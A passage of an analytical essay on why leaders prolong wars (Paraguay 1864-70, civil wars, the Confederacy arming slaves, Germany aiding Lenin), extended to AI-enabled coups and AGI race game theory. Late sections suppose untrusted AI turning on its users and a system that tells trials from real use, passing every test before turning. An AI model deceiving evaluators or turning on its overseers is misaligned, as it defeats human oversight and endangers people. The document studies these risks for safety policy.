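| War ends in conquest | Just over 5% | More than 50% |

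A manoeuvre strategy sends an army's best troops deep behind enemy lines. It can win a war quickly, but an enemy who reacts in time can cut those troops off and destroy them. So large shifts of power are associated with both riskier ways of fighting and longer wars. The last row covers the conquest of either side, including the side that took the risk.

Weisiger also tested the claim that leaders of mixed regimes resist settlement more than others. If that were true, wars should last longest when the losing side is in the middle of the scale from autocracy to democracy. His model allowed for this pattern, but he did not find it. Partly democratic losers fought on for about as long as full autocracies, and wars tended to end sooner the more democratic the loser was.

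This weakens the regime theory more than the idea behind it. In Goemans's later data, a leader's danger is linked to how he loses office, and rulers in more than one kind of regime can fear a coup. Weisiger had no measure of what individual leaders expected to happen to them, so his test could easily miss a motive that leaders share across regime types.

His measure of feared decline is indirect too, as he acknowledges. It misses the Crimean War, in which Britain feared that Russia was about to take Constantinople, because the figures could not reflect something that had not happened yet. It gives high scores to the war between Vietnam and Cambodia and to a Central American war in which he found no clear evidence that anyone feared decline. Without any control variables, the link between power shifts and destructive wars falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance, though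 it holds up in every version he tried with the standard controls.

The 86% is the share of deaths that occurred in long, intense wars, whatever caused them, so it doesn't measure how many deaths fear of decline caused. The two world wars account for most of it, and it leaves out civilians. But in all his case studies of the Second World War in Europe and the Pacific, and of the Iran-Iraq War, he finds that the attacker feared decline or the loss of a temporary advantage. No comparable set of enormous wars between states seems to have come mainly from a ruler's fear for his own safety. On this evidence, fear of national decline has probably done much more damage than personal fear in wars between states, though nobody can say how much more.

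### Paraguay, 1864 to 1870

The Paraguayan War, one of the worst of these wars, had both causes. It may have been the deadliest war between states in the past two centuries, relative to population. Weisiger thinks Paraguay most likely lost more than half its people. The toll is uncertain partly because nobody knows Paraguay's pre-war population. Doratioto (2015), in *Tentativas de paz na Guerra do Paraguai*, puts it at between 318,000 and 400,000, while others have put it as high as a million.

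Paraguay, landlocked between Brazil and Argentina, had kept its independence by playing one off against the other. By 1864 this was no longer working, because Argentina's new president, Bartolomé Mitre, was on good terms with Brazil, and both countries were helping rebels take over Uruguay. With Uruguay in hostile hands, they could close the rivers that connected Paraguay to the sea. The Paraguayan president, Francisco Solano López, reportedly told one of his European advisers that if he did not fight Brazil now, he would have to do so at a worse time. He invaded the Brazilian province of Mato Grosso in December 1864 and the Argentine province of Corrientes the following April.

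López had some grounds for taking on both neighbours, though older histories often treated him as a madman. Paraguay had the largest and best-equipped army in the region, and a powerful Argentine governor, Justo José de Urquiza, had let López expect his support. But Urquiza stayed loyal to Mitre. López had sent his best units hundreds of miles from home, and by September 1865 those furthest forward had surrendered. He showed no interest in talks until 1866, when the Allied armies were entering Paraguay and he could no longer hope to reverse what had happened in Uruguay. Weisiger takes this timing as a sign that fear of decline had driven López, since he began to seek terms once the war could no longer prevent that decline.

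By then Brazil refused to deal with López. In November 1865 Emperor Pedro II forbade any meeting with him or his representatives. Mitre did meet López in September 1866, and Argentina remained willing to negotiate throughout. Weisiger's theory predicts this difference, even though many Argentine leaders wanted to absorb Paraguay and Brazil did not. The Argentines knew that López had reason to fear them. Because the Brazilians knew they had no plan to annex Paraguay, they concluded that he was aggressive by nature.

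Doratioto gives more worldly reasons for Pedro's refusal. A negotiated peace might have encouraged other neighbours to attack Brazil, and after so many sacrifices it would have made the monarchy look weak. If Doratioto is right, Pedro was also worried about keeping his throne. Weisiger replies that the war weakened Pedro because it created the strong army that overthrew him in 1889, though Pedro could hardly have known in 1867 that this would happen.

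López still had a way out, because Brazil cared more about getting him to leave than about killing him. Two diplomats tried to negotiate on that basis in 1867, and both included his departure in their terms.

The first was Charles Washburn, the American minister to Paraguay, who crossed the lines in March to see the Brazilian commander, the Marquis of Caxias. Caxias told him that the Allies would consider peace only if López resigned and left the country. The two men's accounts differ on whether López could leave safely, the point that would have mattered most to him. Washburn recorded that the Allies were prepared to let him go. Caxias wrote that he had not come to Paraguay to help López escape, and that if López meant to run, he had better do it where Caxias could not catch him. When Washburn reported back, López said he would fall with his last soldier and would not give his enemies the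 pleasure of watching him flee.

Five months later López briefly changed his mind. Gerald Gould, the secretary of the British legation in Buenos Aires, had come to collect British subjects and drew up a peace plan on his own initiative. Under the plan, the Allies would respect Paraguay's independence and territory, both armies would go home, and López would leave for Europe once the agreement was signed, with his vice-president taking over. López accepted this as a basis for talks. Gould took it to the Allied camp, where Mitre liked it better than Caxias did, and both commanders forwarded it to their governments. When Gould returned, López had withdrawn his consent. His foreign minister denied that the plan had come from Paraguay and declared that the country would never allow its president to resign and go into exile.

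Doratioto traces the reversal to a letter that a friend in Buenos Aires wrote to López while Gould was away. It reported a fresh revolt against Mitre and advised López to wait for better terms. Two Britons in López's service gave the same explanation. So López was apparently willing to leave only until he thought he might not lose. His talk of honour may also have been sincere. Doratioto thinks he regarded the state as his own property and could not separate its fate from his. But like Maduro, he had been ready to discuss terms for leaving, so he was not refusing on principle.

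It is less clear that anyone could have given him a guarantee he could rely on. No European government had promised to shelter him, and Pedro had not approved the plan. An offer with a named host, safe passage through the Brazilian lines and a deadline would have been a much better test.

In August 1868, after the Allies had captured the river fortress of Humaitá, Caxias urged his government to consider ending the war. He wrote that Brazil had more than avenged its injuries, and that López was too proud to ask for peace while the Allies demanded his departure. Pedro decided to continue the war. The Allies took Paraguay's capital, Asunción, in January 1869, and López fought on for another year with an army largely of old men and boys, until Brazilian troops killed him on 1 March 1870.

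Fear of decline therefore explains how the war began, but from the middle of 1867 its length depended heavily on one man's refusal to leave and another's refusal to talk to him. A credible exit that year might have spared Paraguay the last two and a half years of the war.

### Civil wars

Frightened leaders also do most of their damage outside wars between states. After an ordinary defeat abroad, a government still has its own capital and police, but the loser of a civil war has to live in a country that the winner runs. A leader who gives up his army there has nothing left to protect him.

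In *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, Prorok (2013) studied government and rebel leaders in a random sample of the world's civil wars between 1980 and 2010. She compared leaders whom followers and opponents held responsible for the war with those who could more easily escape blame, for instance because they had inherited it. Leaders held responsible were more likely to be punished if the war went badly. Wars were less likely to end while they were in charge, and they were less likely to make political concessions. Their wars also ended more often in either major victory or total defeat, as we would expect if they kept gambling.

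Prorok's main case is Angola. Jonas Savimbi led the rebel movement UNITA through peace talks in 1989 and signed agreements in 1991 and 1994, and all three broke down. Government soldiers killed him in February 2002, and UNITA signed a ceasefire within six weeks. Prorok argues that Savimbi's fear of punishment, by rivals within UNITA as well as by the government, had undermined the earlier settlements. But the army had nearly beaten UNITA by 2002, so the timing of the peace does not prove that Savimbi was the only obstacle.

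Krcmaric's work on exile supports the same conclusion. In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), he argues that leaders responsible for atrocities now fight longer civil wars because international courts have closed off their best exits. This is closer to a test of exit guarantees than any of the evidence from wars between states, because the change affected the leaders' exit options and not only the leaders themselves.

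Commitment problems prolong civil wars too, since rebels who hand in their weapons can't force the government to keep its promises, and their commander's exile wouldn't protect them. But the evidence for personal fear is much stronger in civil wars than in wars between states. Most wars since 1945 have been civil wars, and Weisiger's 86% doesn't include deaths from them.

### Why a leader's private war tends to stay small

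Goemans's theory is mainly about what leaders want. Weisiger argues that this is incomplete, because a leader can't continue a war on his own. If the war serves his interests and harms everyone else's, he has to persuade soldiers, generals and taxpayers that victory is near or that the enemy refuses to make peace. Each lost battle makes them harder to persuade. Eventually people stop obeying him, or replace him with someone who will settle.

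The more intense the fighting is, the faster they find out. A leader can keep a small war in a distant country going for years because few people at home are paying attention, but he can't mislead them for long about an intense war close to home. Wars that only the leader wants should therefore rarely be both long and intense. Weisiger's data are consistent with this. More intense wars reached a settlement sooner where power had shifted little before the war, but took particularly long to settle where it had shifted a lot.

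Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, invaded Tanzania in 1978, probably to distract an army that he thought was about to overthrow him. When the Tanzanians counter-attacked, many of his soldiers refused to fight, and he lost power within months. In October 1918, German admirals ordered the fleet out for a last battle against the British. The crews knew the war was already lost and mutinied. The revolt spread from Kiel to the rest of the country, and the battle never took place. Both gambles failed because they depended on people who would not take part, like the officials who helped Speer to frustrate Hitler's demolition order.

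But the German mutiny came 21 months after the submarine decision, and nothing like it happened in Paraguay. López made disobedience extremely dangerous. *Court of Blood*, an article on his treason trials, reports that he had Wenceslao Robles, a senior commander, executed in early 1866 after Robles drunkenly criticised his generalship. In 1867 a corporal was sentenced to 500 lashes for speaking with awe of the enemy fleet. Desertions increased that year, and López broke up a whole cavalry regiment because some of its men had defected to the Allies.

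According to *Silva Paranhos and the Origins of Paraguay Post-Lopez (1869)*, many Paraguayans remained loyal to López even after the Allies had taken the capital and were setting up a new government there. Terror does not fully explain this loyalty. They also believed they were fighting for their country's existence, which was not a foolish belief given what many Argentines wanted. Followers are a good check on a leader who is gambling only for himself, but a poor one when they share his fear. This may be the main reason wars over national decline grow so much larger.

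### Machines in place of followers

If the need for followers has kept leaders' private wars small, a ruler who needed fewer of them could fight for longer. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the same point about seizing power. People trying to take over a country have always needed many others to cooperate, and some attempts have failed because enough soldiers and officials refused. AI systems that can do their work would remove this safeguard. A fairly small force of machines might be enough, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the other units stayed out of the way.

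A ruler who is losing a war could use such systems to replace soldiers who no longer want to fight, and to watch and intimidate the people he still needs. Drones that obey whoever holds the codes will go out for a pointless last battle even when sailors might refuse to put to sea.

Suppose a war that only the leader wants kills 5,000 people a month, and each month there is a 10% chance that his followers force him to stop. If nothing else ends the war first, it will last ten months on average and kill 50,000 people. If machines reduce the monthly chance to 2%, the averages rise to 50 months and 250,000 deaths. An offer of exile that he would have accepted at the start would then save five times as many lives, although his motives are the same.

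We would then underestimate what exit guarantees could do in future if we judged by the past record. Suppose leaders' fear for themselves has caused 10 of every 100 war deaths and other motives have caused 90. If machines made wars caused by that fear five times as deadly and left other wars unchanged, personal fear would cause 50 deaths out of 140, or 36%. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real ones.

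The assumption that other wars would stay the same is also doubtful. Exhausted soldiers mutiny in wars over national decline too, though later, so a government that could replace them could also prolong those wars. If both kinds of war became five times as deadly, the share of deaths that exile could prevent would still be 10%, though the total would be far larger. If followers restrain leaders' private wars more than other wars, as Weisiger's argument implies, that share should rise, but probably by much less than in the example.

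For now, military machines depend on many people to build, repair and fuel them and to keep the data centres running, and any of these people could refuse, as the German sailors did. This limit would weaken gradually as AI systems took over more of the work, probably first in rich countries with large industries, where leaders who lose office are usually safe anyway. A ruler elsewhere might import such systems, but he would then depend on a foreign supplier who could cut him off.

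An untrusted AI, though, might not obey the ruler either. Human disobedience has often helped to end wars, since soldiers who refuse to fight usually want to go home. We have no reason to assume that an AI system with its own aims would want the fighting to end. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and similar training might restore some of the restraint that human followers now provide. But a ruler whose troops have already refused orders would look for a system without that training.

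## Have desperate sides given power to agents they did not trust?

A state that starts a risky war, as Japan did in 1941, still commands its own army. A side that arms an agent it does not trust faces the added danger that the agent may turn on it. The losing Confederacy took something like this risk when it voted to enlist enslaved men in the last weeks of the American Civil War, as did a hard-pressed Germany when it helped Lenin return to Russia in 1917. Offering Jefferson Davis or the Kaiser a comfortable exile would have changed little in either case.

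### The Confederacy, 1864–65

By January 1864 the Confederacy, the eleven slaveholding states that had broken away from the United States, had lost more than a third of its territory. In a letter to their fellow commanders, *Patrick Cleburne's Proposal to Arm Slaves*, General Cleburne and thirteen of his officers proposed training a large reserve of enslaved men as soldiers. The North could recruit its own citizens, European immigrants and escaped slaves, while the South had only the white men who were not yet in the army. Slavery had also become a military weakness, because enslaved people passed information to Union troops, and owners near the front stopped supporting the war to save their property. Cleburne also hoped that emancipation would bring help from Britain and France.

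He considered whether such soldiers would be loyal. He wrote that enslaved people were already dangerous to the South, but would be "a thousand fold more dangerous" if armed and trained. He therefore argued that the South had to free the soldiers and their wives and children, and promise freedom to every slave who stayed loyal, to give them a reason to want it to win.

Davis, the Confederate president, ordered the generals to stop discussing the plan, according to *Black Confederates*, an article for history teachers. Graham (2021), in *Jefferson Davis on the Employment of Slaves*, points out that Davis reopened the question himself ten months later, after the loss of Atlanta. In a message to Congress, he asked for 40,000 enslaved labourers and still opposed making them soldiers. But he added that if the only alternative to making them soldiers were ever subjugation, there could be no doubt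 what to decide. He reprinted the message in his memoirs, in a chapter that RootsWeb hosts as *Military Laws and Measures*.

Robert E. Lee, the Confederacy's most admired general, went much further in *Letter from Robert E. Lee to Andrew Hunter*, dated 11 January 1865. He called slavery the best relation that could exist between the two races in the South, but he expected the war to destroy it. He thought the enemy would free the slaves and use them against the South unless the South used them first. He wanted to free slaves as soon as they enlisted, because he did not expect them to fight for the promise of freedom later when they could get it immediately by going over to the enemy.

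| Date | Proposal or rule | Role of the enslaved men | What they would get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1864 | Cleburne | Soldiers | Freedom for them and their families, and in time for all who stayed loyal |
| November 1864 | Davis | Labourers | Freedom after faithful service |
| January 1865 | Lee | Soldiers | Freedom on enlistment, and freedom for their families after the war |
| 13 March 1865 | Act of Congress | Soldiers | No change in status unless owner and state agreed |
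| 23 March 1865 | Army orders | Soldiers | A freedman's rights, as far as the owner could grant them |

Howell Cobb, who commanded Georgia's reserves, opposed making soldiers of slaves in a letter to the secretary of war, *Major-General Howell Cobb to James A. Seddon, January 8, 1865*. "If slaves will make good soldiers our whole theory of slavery is wrong", he wrote, though he was sure that they would not. He thought white soldiers would leave the army as soon as black soldiers joined it, and that the government could find enough white volunteers if it let them enlist on easier terms. He would even have preferred abolishing slavery in exchange for British and French help to relying on black soldiers.

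The House passed an enlistment bill on 20 February by 40 votes to 37. Davis recalled that the Senate then defeated it by one vote, and that it passed only after Virginia's legislature instructed the state's senators to support it. The Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Confederate Law Authorizing the Enlistment of Black Soldiers* reproduces the law and the orders that followed. The law let Davis ask owners for their slaves, and capped any later call on a state at a quarter of its enslaved men aged 18 to 45. It did not free anyone. The army tried to make up for this by taking only men who agreed to serve and whose owners granted them a freedman's rights in writing.

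The law produced very few soldiers before Lee surrendered on 9 April, less than four weeks after Davis signed it. *Black Confederates* cites the historian David Blight's estimate that fewer than 200 black soldiers served in the Confederate ranks, and reports that the two companies that Union troops found in Richmond never went into battle. By comparison, the Union army enlisted about 180,000 black soldiers.

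### Why the slaveholders waited

Jenkins and Napolio (2024), in *Arming the Enslaved?*, blame the Confederate Congress for much of the delay. Congress had no organised parties, so nobody could discipline a member such as William Porcher Miles, the chairman of the House military committee. Miles repeatedly tried to defeat the proposals, although most members from his former party voted for the final bill. Davis also caused part of the delay. He had silenced Cleburne, and as late as November 1864 he called the need for black soldiers improbable.

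Jenkins and Napolio also conclude that a member's investment in slavery had no independent association with his votes. This seems to conflict with their own analysis of two votes on 20 February, in which members with more invested in the slave economy were more likely to vote no. The historian Bruce Levine gives slaveholding much more weight. He says in UC Santa Cruz's *New book on startling Confederate policy during Civil War* that owners would not give up their slaves even to save the Confederacy. Cook (2006), in *Review of Bruce Levine's Confederate Emancipation*, reports Levine's finding that support in Congress came mostly from members for districts that the enemy had occupied or threatened, or where slavery was already dying out. Cook finds this plausible but would have liked statistics.

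If Levine is right, the delay had a logic that we can put into numbers. Suppose slaveholders lose 100 if the South is defeated and nothing if it wins with slavery intact. If it wins with freed black soldiers they lose 60, because slavery goes but they keep their land and their government. Let *p* be the chance of winning with white soldiers alone and *r* the chance with black soldiers as well. The average loss is 100(1 − *p*) without black soldiers and 100 − 40*r* with them, so slaveholders prefer to enlist them only when

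*p* < 0.4*r*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that early in 1864 *p* was 0.3 and *r* was 0.6. The owners refuse because *p* is above the threshold of 0.24, even though enlistment would double the chance of victory. Suppose that by March 1865 *p* had fallen to 0.01 and *r* to 0.03. Now *p* is below the threshold of 0.012, so they accept, though enlistment adds only two percentage points to the chance of victory. If a remedy destroys most of what people are fighting for, they can rationally put it off until it is nearly useless.

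Many slaveholders reasoned less coolly than this. Levine says they refused to accept that they were losing, and Cobb's confidence in white volunteers is consistent with that.

Distrust of the soldiers themselves also contributed. On 14 January 1865 Miles wrote to General Beauregard to ask what use there was in putting men, white or black, into the army if it could not keep them there. According to the summary of his letter in UNC Libraries' *14 January 1865* (2015), he was retreating from an earlier idea of arming slaves because he feared they would desert to the Union, but Jenkins and Napolio present him as an opponent throughout. Letters on HistoryNet show that even after the law passed, Lee's headquarters had trouble getting owners to release men.

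Enslaved people had little reason to trust the Confederacy either. Levine says that only a handful responded, and that enslaved people followed the war closely through their own networks and asked why they should fight for a country that was not theirs.

A safe exit for Davis was conceivable. General Sherman recalled in his memoirs that in March 1865 President Lincoln hinted he would be glad if Davis escaped abroad without Lincoln's knowledge. A successor might have made peace a little sooner, since Davis was more determined to fight on than many of his colleagues. But reunion on Lincoln's terms meant the end of slavery, so slave owners would have lost just as much if Davis had escaped.

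### Germany and Lenin, 1917

Germany took only weeks to decide to help Lenin. He led the Bolsheviks, a Russian revolutionary party, and was living in Zurich when the Tsar fell in March 1917. He wanted Russia out of the war, so Russia's allies did not want to help him get home. On 9 April, three days after the United States declared war on Germany, he and about thirty other people left Zurich to cross Germany by train. The German chancellor, foreign ministry and army high command had approved the journey.

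German officials expected chaos more than they expected a Bolshevik government. Early that April Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, Germany's minister in Copenhagen, advised Berlin to support the extremists against the moderates. He thought that within about three months Russia might be in such disorder that the German army could defeat it.

It took longer than that, but the result was better than he had hoped. The Bolsheviks seized power in November and signed an armistice in December. In March 1918, Russia signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, giving up Poland, Ukraine, Finland and the Baltic provinces, which held roughly a third of its people. Germany could then move dozens of divisions to France for its spring offensive, though it kept about a million men in the east to hold the territory it had gained. The offensive failed, and the treaty lapsed when Germany lost the war that November.

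We can't credit all of this to the train. The Russian army was already falling apart, and Lenin might have found another way home. But many Bolsheviks in Petrograd were ready to cooperate with the new government until he arrived and talked them out of it, so his journey probably did matter.

The Germans knew in general terms that they were taking a risk. Lenin had never hidden that he wanted a revolution in Germany too. In 1915 Brockdorff-Rantzau had discussed an earlier plan to work with Russian revolutionaries. He wrote that using such forces might be risky, but that refusing them for fear of losing control would be admitting weakness. After the war General Ludendorff called Lenin's journey justified on military grounds, but complained that the government should have kept Russia's collapse from dragging Germany down too. Max Hoffmann, who had been chief of staff on the eastern front, wrote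 that nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Both men were defending their reputations, and Ludendorff's own high command had approved the journey.

The danger reached Berlin in 1918, when the new Soviet embassy there paid for revolutionary propaganda. The German government expelled the embassy's staff on 5 November, four days before the monarchy fell. But defeat and hunger did far more than the embassy to cause the revolution.

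Germany's help to Lenin is a weaker precedent than the Confederate one. Germany gave him a train journey and later money, not weapons or command over German forces. It was fighting on two fronts and its cities were hungry, but the scheme required so little of Germany that a government under much less pressure might have tried it. Nothing suggests that the Kaiser's fear for his own safety had much to do with the decision. The officials involved wanted to win the war, and they would have wanted the same under another ruler.

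### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. Ukrainian units have therefore fitted some drones with software that can steer them over the last few hundred metres after the pilot has picked a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. She also found that people still made the decision to attack, so Ukraine may not be a present-day case of a desperate side giving power to an agent it does not trust.

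Shortage clearly encouraged the use of this software, but using it isn't giving power to AI recklessly. The software does one narrow task for a few seconds, and soldiers use it because it is more dependable than a jammed radio. Giving an AI system command of a unit, with freedom to choose its own targets and plans, would be a very different step.

### Delay and control

The Confederacy debated for 14 months after Cleburne's letter, while Germany decided within weeks of the Tsar's fall. The main reason for the difference seems to be that the people who would be harmed by the gamble had power over the decision in the Confederacy but not in Germany. Slaveholders would have lost their property and their social order, and they dominated the Congress that had to approve the plan. In Germany a few officials could decide among themselves, and they expected the harm to fall on Russia.

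A government that wanted to empower an untrusted AI would probably be in a position closer to Germany's. A few people could decide in secret, and they might expect any harm to come later or to fall on the enemy. Nobody would have to give up property or admit that a theory was wrong. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they give little reason to expect a long public argument to slow such a decision.

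The Confederacy also tried to recruit enslaved men without giving them a reason to be loyal. Congress accepted the enlistment that Cleburne and Lee wanted, but not the freedom that was supposed to make it safe. By Cleburne's reasoning, this was the most dangerous combination, because it would have armed men who still had every reason to turn on their owners. The army's orders reduced the danger by requiring each recruit's consent and by limiting units to companies, or at most four companies from a single estate. Those limits also made the force too small to matter, so commanders would have had good reason to relax them if the war had lasted longer.

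Germany had even less control. The seal on Lenin's carriage was largely his own condition, because he did not want to look like a German agent. Once he reached Russia, Germany could influence him only with money, and he needed that less after he controlled a state.

The Union's black regiments were far more successful. They served under white officers, but they were reliable because most of the men wanted the Union to win. Lee understood this, so he wrote that the Confederate army's chief aim should be to secure its black recruits' fidelity by giving them a personal interest in the outcome.

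### Where the comparison with AI fails

These cases are evidence of how people in power behave when they need help from somebody they distrust, but much weaker evidence of what an AI system would do with the power. The enslaved men had an excellent reason to oppose the government that wanted to arm them, and everyone knew what it was. Lenin had been publishing his aims for years. Because Cleburne and Lee knew what the recruits wanted, they could design a bargain that might have won them over. A ruler who does not know what an AI system's aims are, or whether it has stable aims at all, cannot tell what would make it loyal.

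Human agents were also slow. A recruit needed months of training, and Lenin took power almost seven months after he arrived in Petrograd. Germany had time to watch him and change its policy. An AI system with access to weapons or computer networks could do serious damage before anyone noticed a problem, and a government close to defeat would be paying less attention than usual.

Unlike Lenin, an AI system can also be copied. A government with enough computers can run thousands of copies of one system, and they are likely to share the same faults. Suppose an army relies on ten human officers, each with an independent 10% chance of changing sides. The chance that six or more do so is about one in 7,000. If the army relies instead on ten copies of an AI system with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would turn every copy against it, the chance of losing all ten at once is one in ten. Human defections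 are not fully independent, as the German sailors' mutiny showed, but people usually have to persuade one another before they act together.

Copying also helps those deciding whether to use an AI system, because developers can run it through thousands of trials before anyone gives it a weapon, and retrain it if it fails. Neither Davis nor the German high command could do anything like that. But a losing side may think it doesn't have time for trials, and a system that can tell a trial from real use might pass every trial and still turn on its users.

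## Does fear of falling behind push states towards unsafe AI?

Even in peacetime, a government may cut back on safety testing to finish first if it believes a rival is about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Several game theorists have worked out when this would be rational. It depends on what each state expects the other to do and how bad coming second would be.

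### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2025, revised May 2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that when only the first country to deploy AGI wins anything, we can't expect two rivals to be careful with it just because it could ruin them both, or to be more careful the worse the ruin would be.

In his model, either of two countries can deploy AGI. Let *V* be the value of the system if it works as intended, π the chance that it does, and *D* the harm to each country if it doesn't. The country that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. The other country, the follower, gets a share *S* of the value. On average the leader receives

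(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and the follower receives

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected harm, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for both, because a runaway AI would hurt the country that waited as much as the country that built it. It therefore cancels out when a country compares leading with following. As long as *S* is below one half, leading is better whenever

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π].

In words, a country deploys once the prize covers the cost, after allowing for the chance of failure and the rival's share, regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

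In an invented example, the cost is 10, the chance of success is 0.8, AGI is worth 30 and the follower's share is zero. If a catastrophe does 100 of harm to each country, the leader can expect −6 and the follower −20. If the harm is 1,000 each, they can expect −186 and −200. Going first is better by 14 in both cases, although each country would do better, at zero, if nobody deployed.

With the smaller catastrophe, a country without a rival would wait to deploy AGI until it was worth at least 37.5, but a country in the race deploys as soon as it is worth 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because a country in it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. With the larger catastrophe, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5, so a worse disaster widens the range in which a country deploys recklessly.

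Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country avoids war by holding its fire, so more destructive weapons give it a stronger reason to wait. In the AGI race, waiting does not protect a country from its rival's mistakes.

A country that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, going first lowers the risk of catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.2. That reduction is worth 10 if the harm from a catastrophe is set at 100, and 100 if it is set at 1,000, so here the country has more reason to deploy when the catastrophe would be worse. By the same arithmetic, a country that thought its rival more careful would have a reason to let the rival go first. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified their haste by saying that competitors would be less careful.

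He also doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race. It might convince both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that belief wouldn't affect their decision. An accident would help only if it led governments to change the rewards and penalties.

### How much second place is worth

Tan assumes that *S* is close to zero because he thinks the first country with a working AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

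If second place were worth a fifth of the prize, the value at which countries deploy would rise from 12.5 to about 21. The suicide region would still exist, but countries would enter it later and have more time for safety research.

The claim that second place would be nearly worthless is far from settled. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) leaves open whether an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance or only temporary gains. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which would make little sense if the follower had already lost everything.

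### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs without asking anyone to be more cautious. The first makes the leader alone liable for an unsafe deployment. The leader would have to deposit a sum before deploying AGI, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The follower pays nothing, so this cost doesn't cancel out.

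In the example, a liability of 100, equal to the loss from the catastrophe, would keep a country from deploying until AGI was worth 37.5, which would close the suicide region. Tan recommends twice that liability, because the leader's mistake harms two countries. At 200, the leader would wait until AGI was worth 62.5, the point at which deploying becomes worthwhile for both countries together. He admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but expects smaller sums to discourage some unsafe deployments. A government could impose such a rule on companies, but it is harder to see who could impose one on the United States or China.

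The second remedy is to share the prize. Tan builds on a 2020 proposal for a "windfall clause", a promise by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits. If the follower were sure of half the value, a country would gain nothing by going first and would still bear the cost. In the example, a 40% share for the follower is enough to delay deployment until it benefits the two countries jointly. With the larger catastrophe, the share must be about 49%.

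But promises to share face a commitment problem, since a winner strong enough to dominate its rivals is also strong enough to break its promise. Such promises are least believable when second place would otherwise be worthless, which is when they are most needed in Tan's model.

He also considers inspections. If they showed that a rival was years from AGI, the leading country would have time to be careful. But if they showed that the leader was close to AGI, the country behind might deploy an unsafe system at once rather than lose. Of the situations in the model, this one comes closest to gambling for resurrection.

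### When restraint can hold

A second model gives a more hopeful result. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each of two countries chooses between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by neglecting safety. The first to develop AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c* to reflect the added risks.

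Restraint by both countries is stable when neither would gain by breaking it alone, which is true if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, accelerating alone improves a country's prospects by 24, before accounting for the risk. The table shows the country's average payoff when the risk lowers those prospects by less than 24 and when it lowers them by more.

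| What the countries do | Payoff if *c* is 10 | Payoff if *c* is 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 74 | 54 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 26 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. When *c* is 30, a country that trusts its rival to keep to the normal pace will do the same. But racing remains stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by joining in. The countries then need a way to convince each other that they will keep to the normal pace.

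Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which countries choose again each year until AGI arrives. If AGI is likely to take a long time, the profits from ordinary AI in the meantime matter more than the final prize, and countries can keep up restraint more easily if a steady pace earns more. This effect weakens as AGI gets closer.

The second table column also shows Tan's cancellation effect, although his result seems to contradict theirs. A country whose rival is accelerating gains 24 by doing the same, whether *c* is 10 or 30. The models differ in what else could happen.

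| | Tan | Abraham and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens if a country holds back | Its rival deploys | Its rival may hold back too |
| When both face a catastrophe | When anyone deploys before safety research is finished | When at least one of them accelerates |
| Value of second place | Almost nothing | Positive, and it can be large |
| Effect of a larger catastrophe | None on the decision | It can make restraint stable |

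Tan defends his assumption by saying that the race has already begun, so a country has to take its rival's acceleration for granted. Real governments would probably be less sure. Let *h* be the chance that the rival will hold back. In both models, a country then does better to hold back itself if

*h* × (expected cost of the catastrophe) > gain from going first.

In the second model's example, the gain is 24. The country has to be more than 80% sure of its rival if the loss from the catastrophe is 30, but 10% is enough if the loss is 240. In Tan's example, the gain is 14, and the country needs to be 70% sure if the loss is 100 but only 7% sure if it is 1,000.

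So a larger possible catastrophe does deter states, unless each is certain that the other will go ahead. Tan's result covers that case, where *h* is zero. The danger he describes is real, but a little doubt about the rival removes it if the possible disaster is bad enough. Telling a government that its rival will never slow down is therefore dangerous, because it could eliminate that doubt.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

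RAND, the American research institute where Abraham and her colleagues wrote their paper, has also asked people to act out such a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. In the first half, players read US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company said that it had already reached AGI and asked the government for support. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players had to advise the president on how to respond.

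RAND chooses players for their careers and knowledge, and each two-hour session has 10 to 16 of them, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on a sister exercise about rogue AI. Six runs of that size would involve 60 to 96 people. Rich Girven of RAND describes the players across the series as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

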